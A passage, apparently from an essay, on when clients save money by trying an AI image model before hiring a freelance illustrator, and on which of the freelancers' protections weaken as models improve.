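Trying the model first lowers the client's expected cost whenever its chance of success, $p$, is greater than $t/H$, the cost of a trial divided by the person's fee. Suppose a person charges $500 and a trial costs $30, most of it for the client's time. The model then has to succeed more than 6% of the time to be worth trying. At 2.5%, the client would lose money on average by trying it. At 41.3%, the expected cost falls to about $324, and the freelancer loses about two jobs in five even though the model fails more often than it succeeds.

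This assumes that the client can recognise a good result, which many can't. Some will accept a picture that a professional would have rejected, so freelancers will lose more work than you would expect from the success rate. Others will find checking the pictures so tedious that they hire someone they trust instead.

The next improvements in models will weaken some of the four protections more than others. Better consistency and fewer errors directly threaten comic artists, book illustrators and people who earn a living correcting AI pictures. The value of exclusive rights depends on courts and legislatures. The protection that comes from working closely with clients depends on whether clients want to talk to a person about what they need. Many still do, but that doesn't help beginners who have no clients yet.
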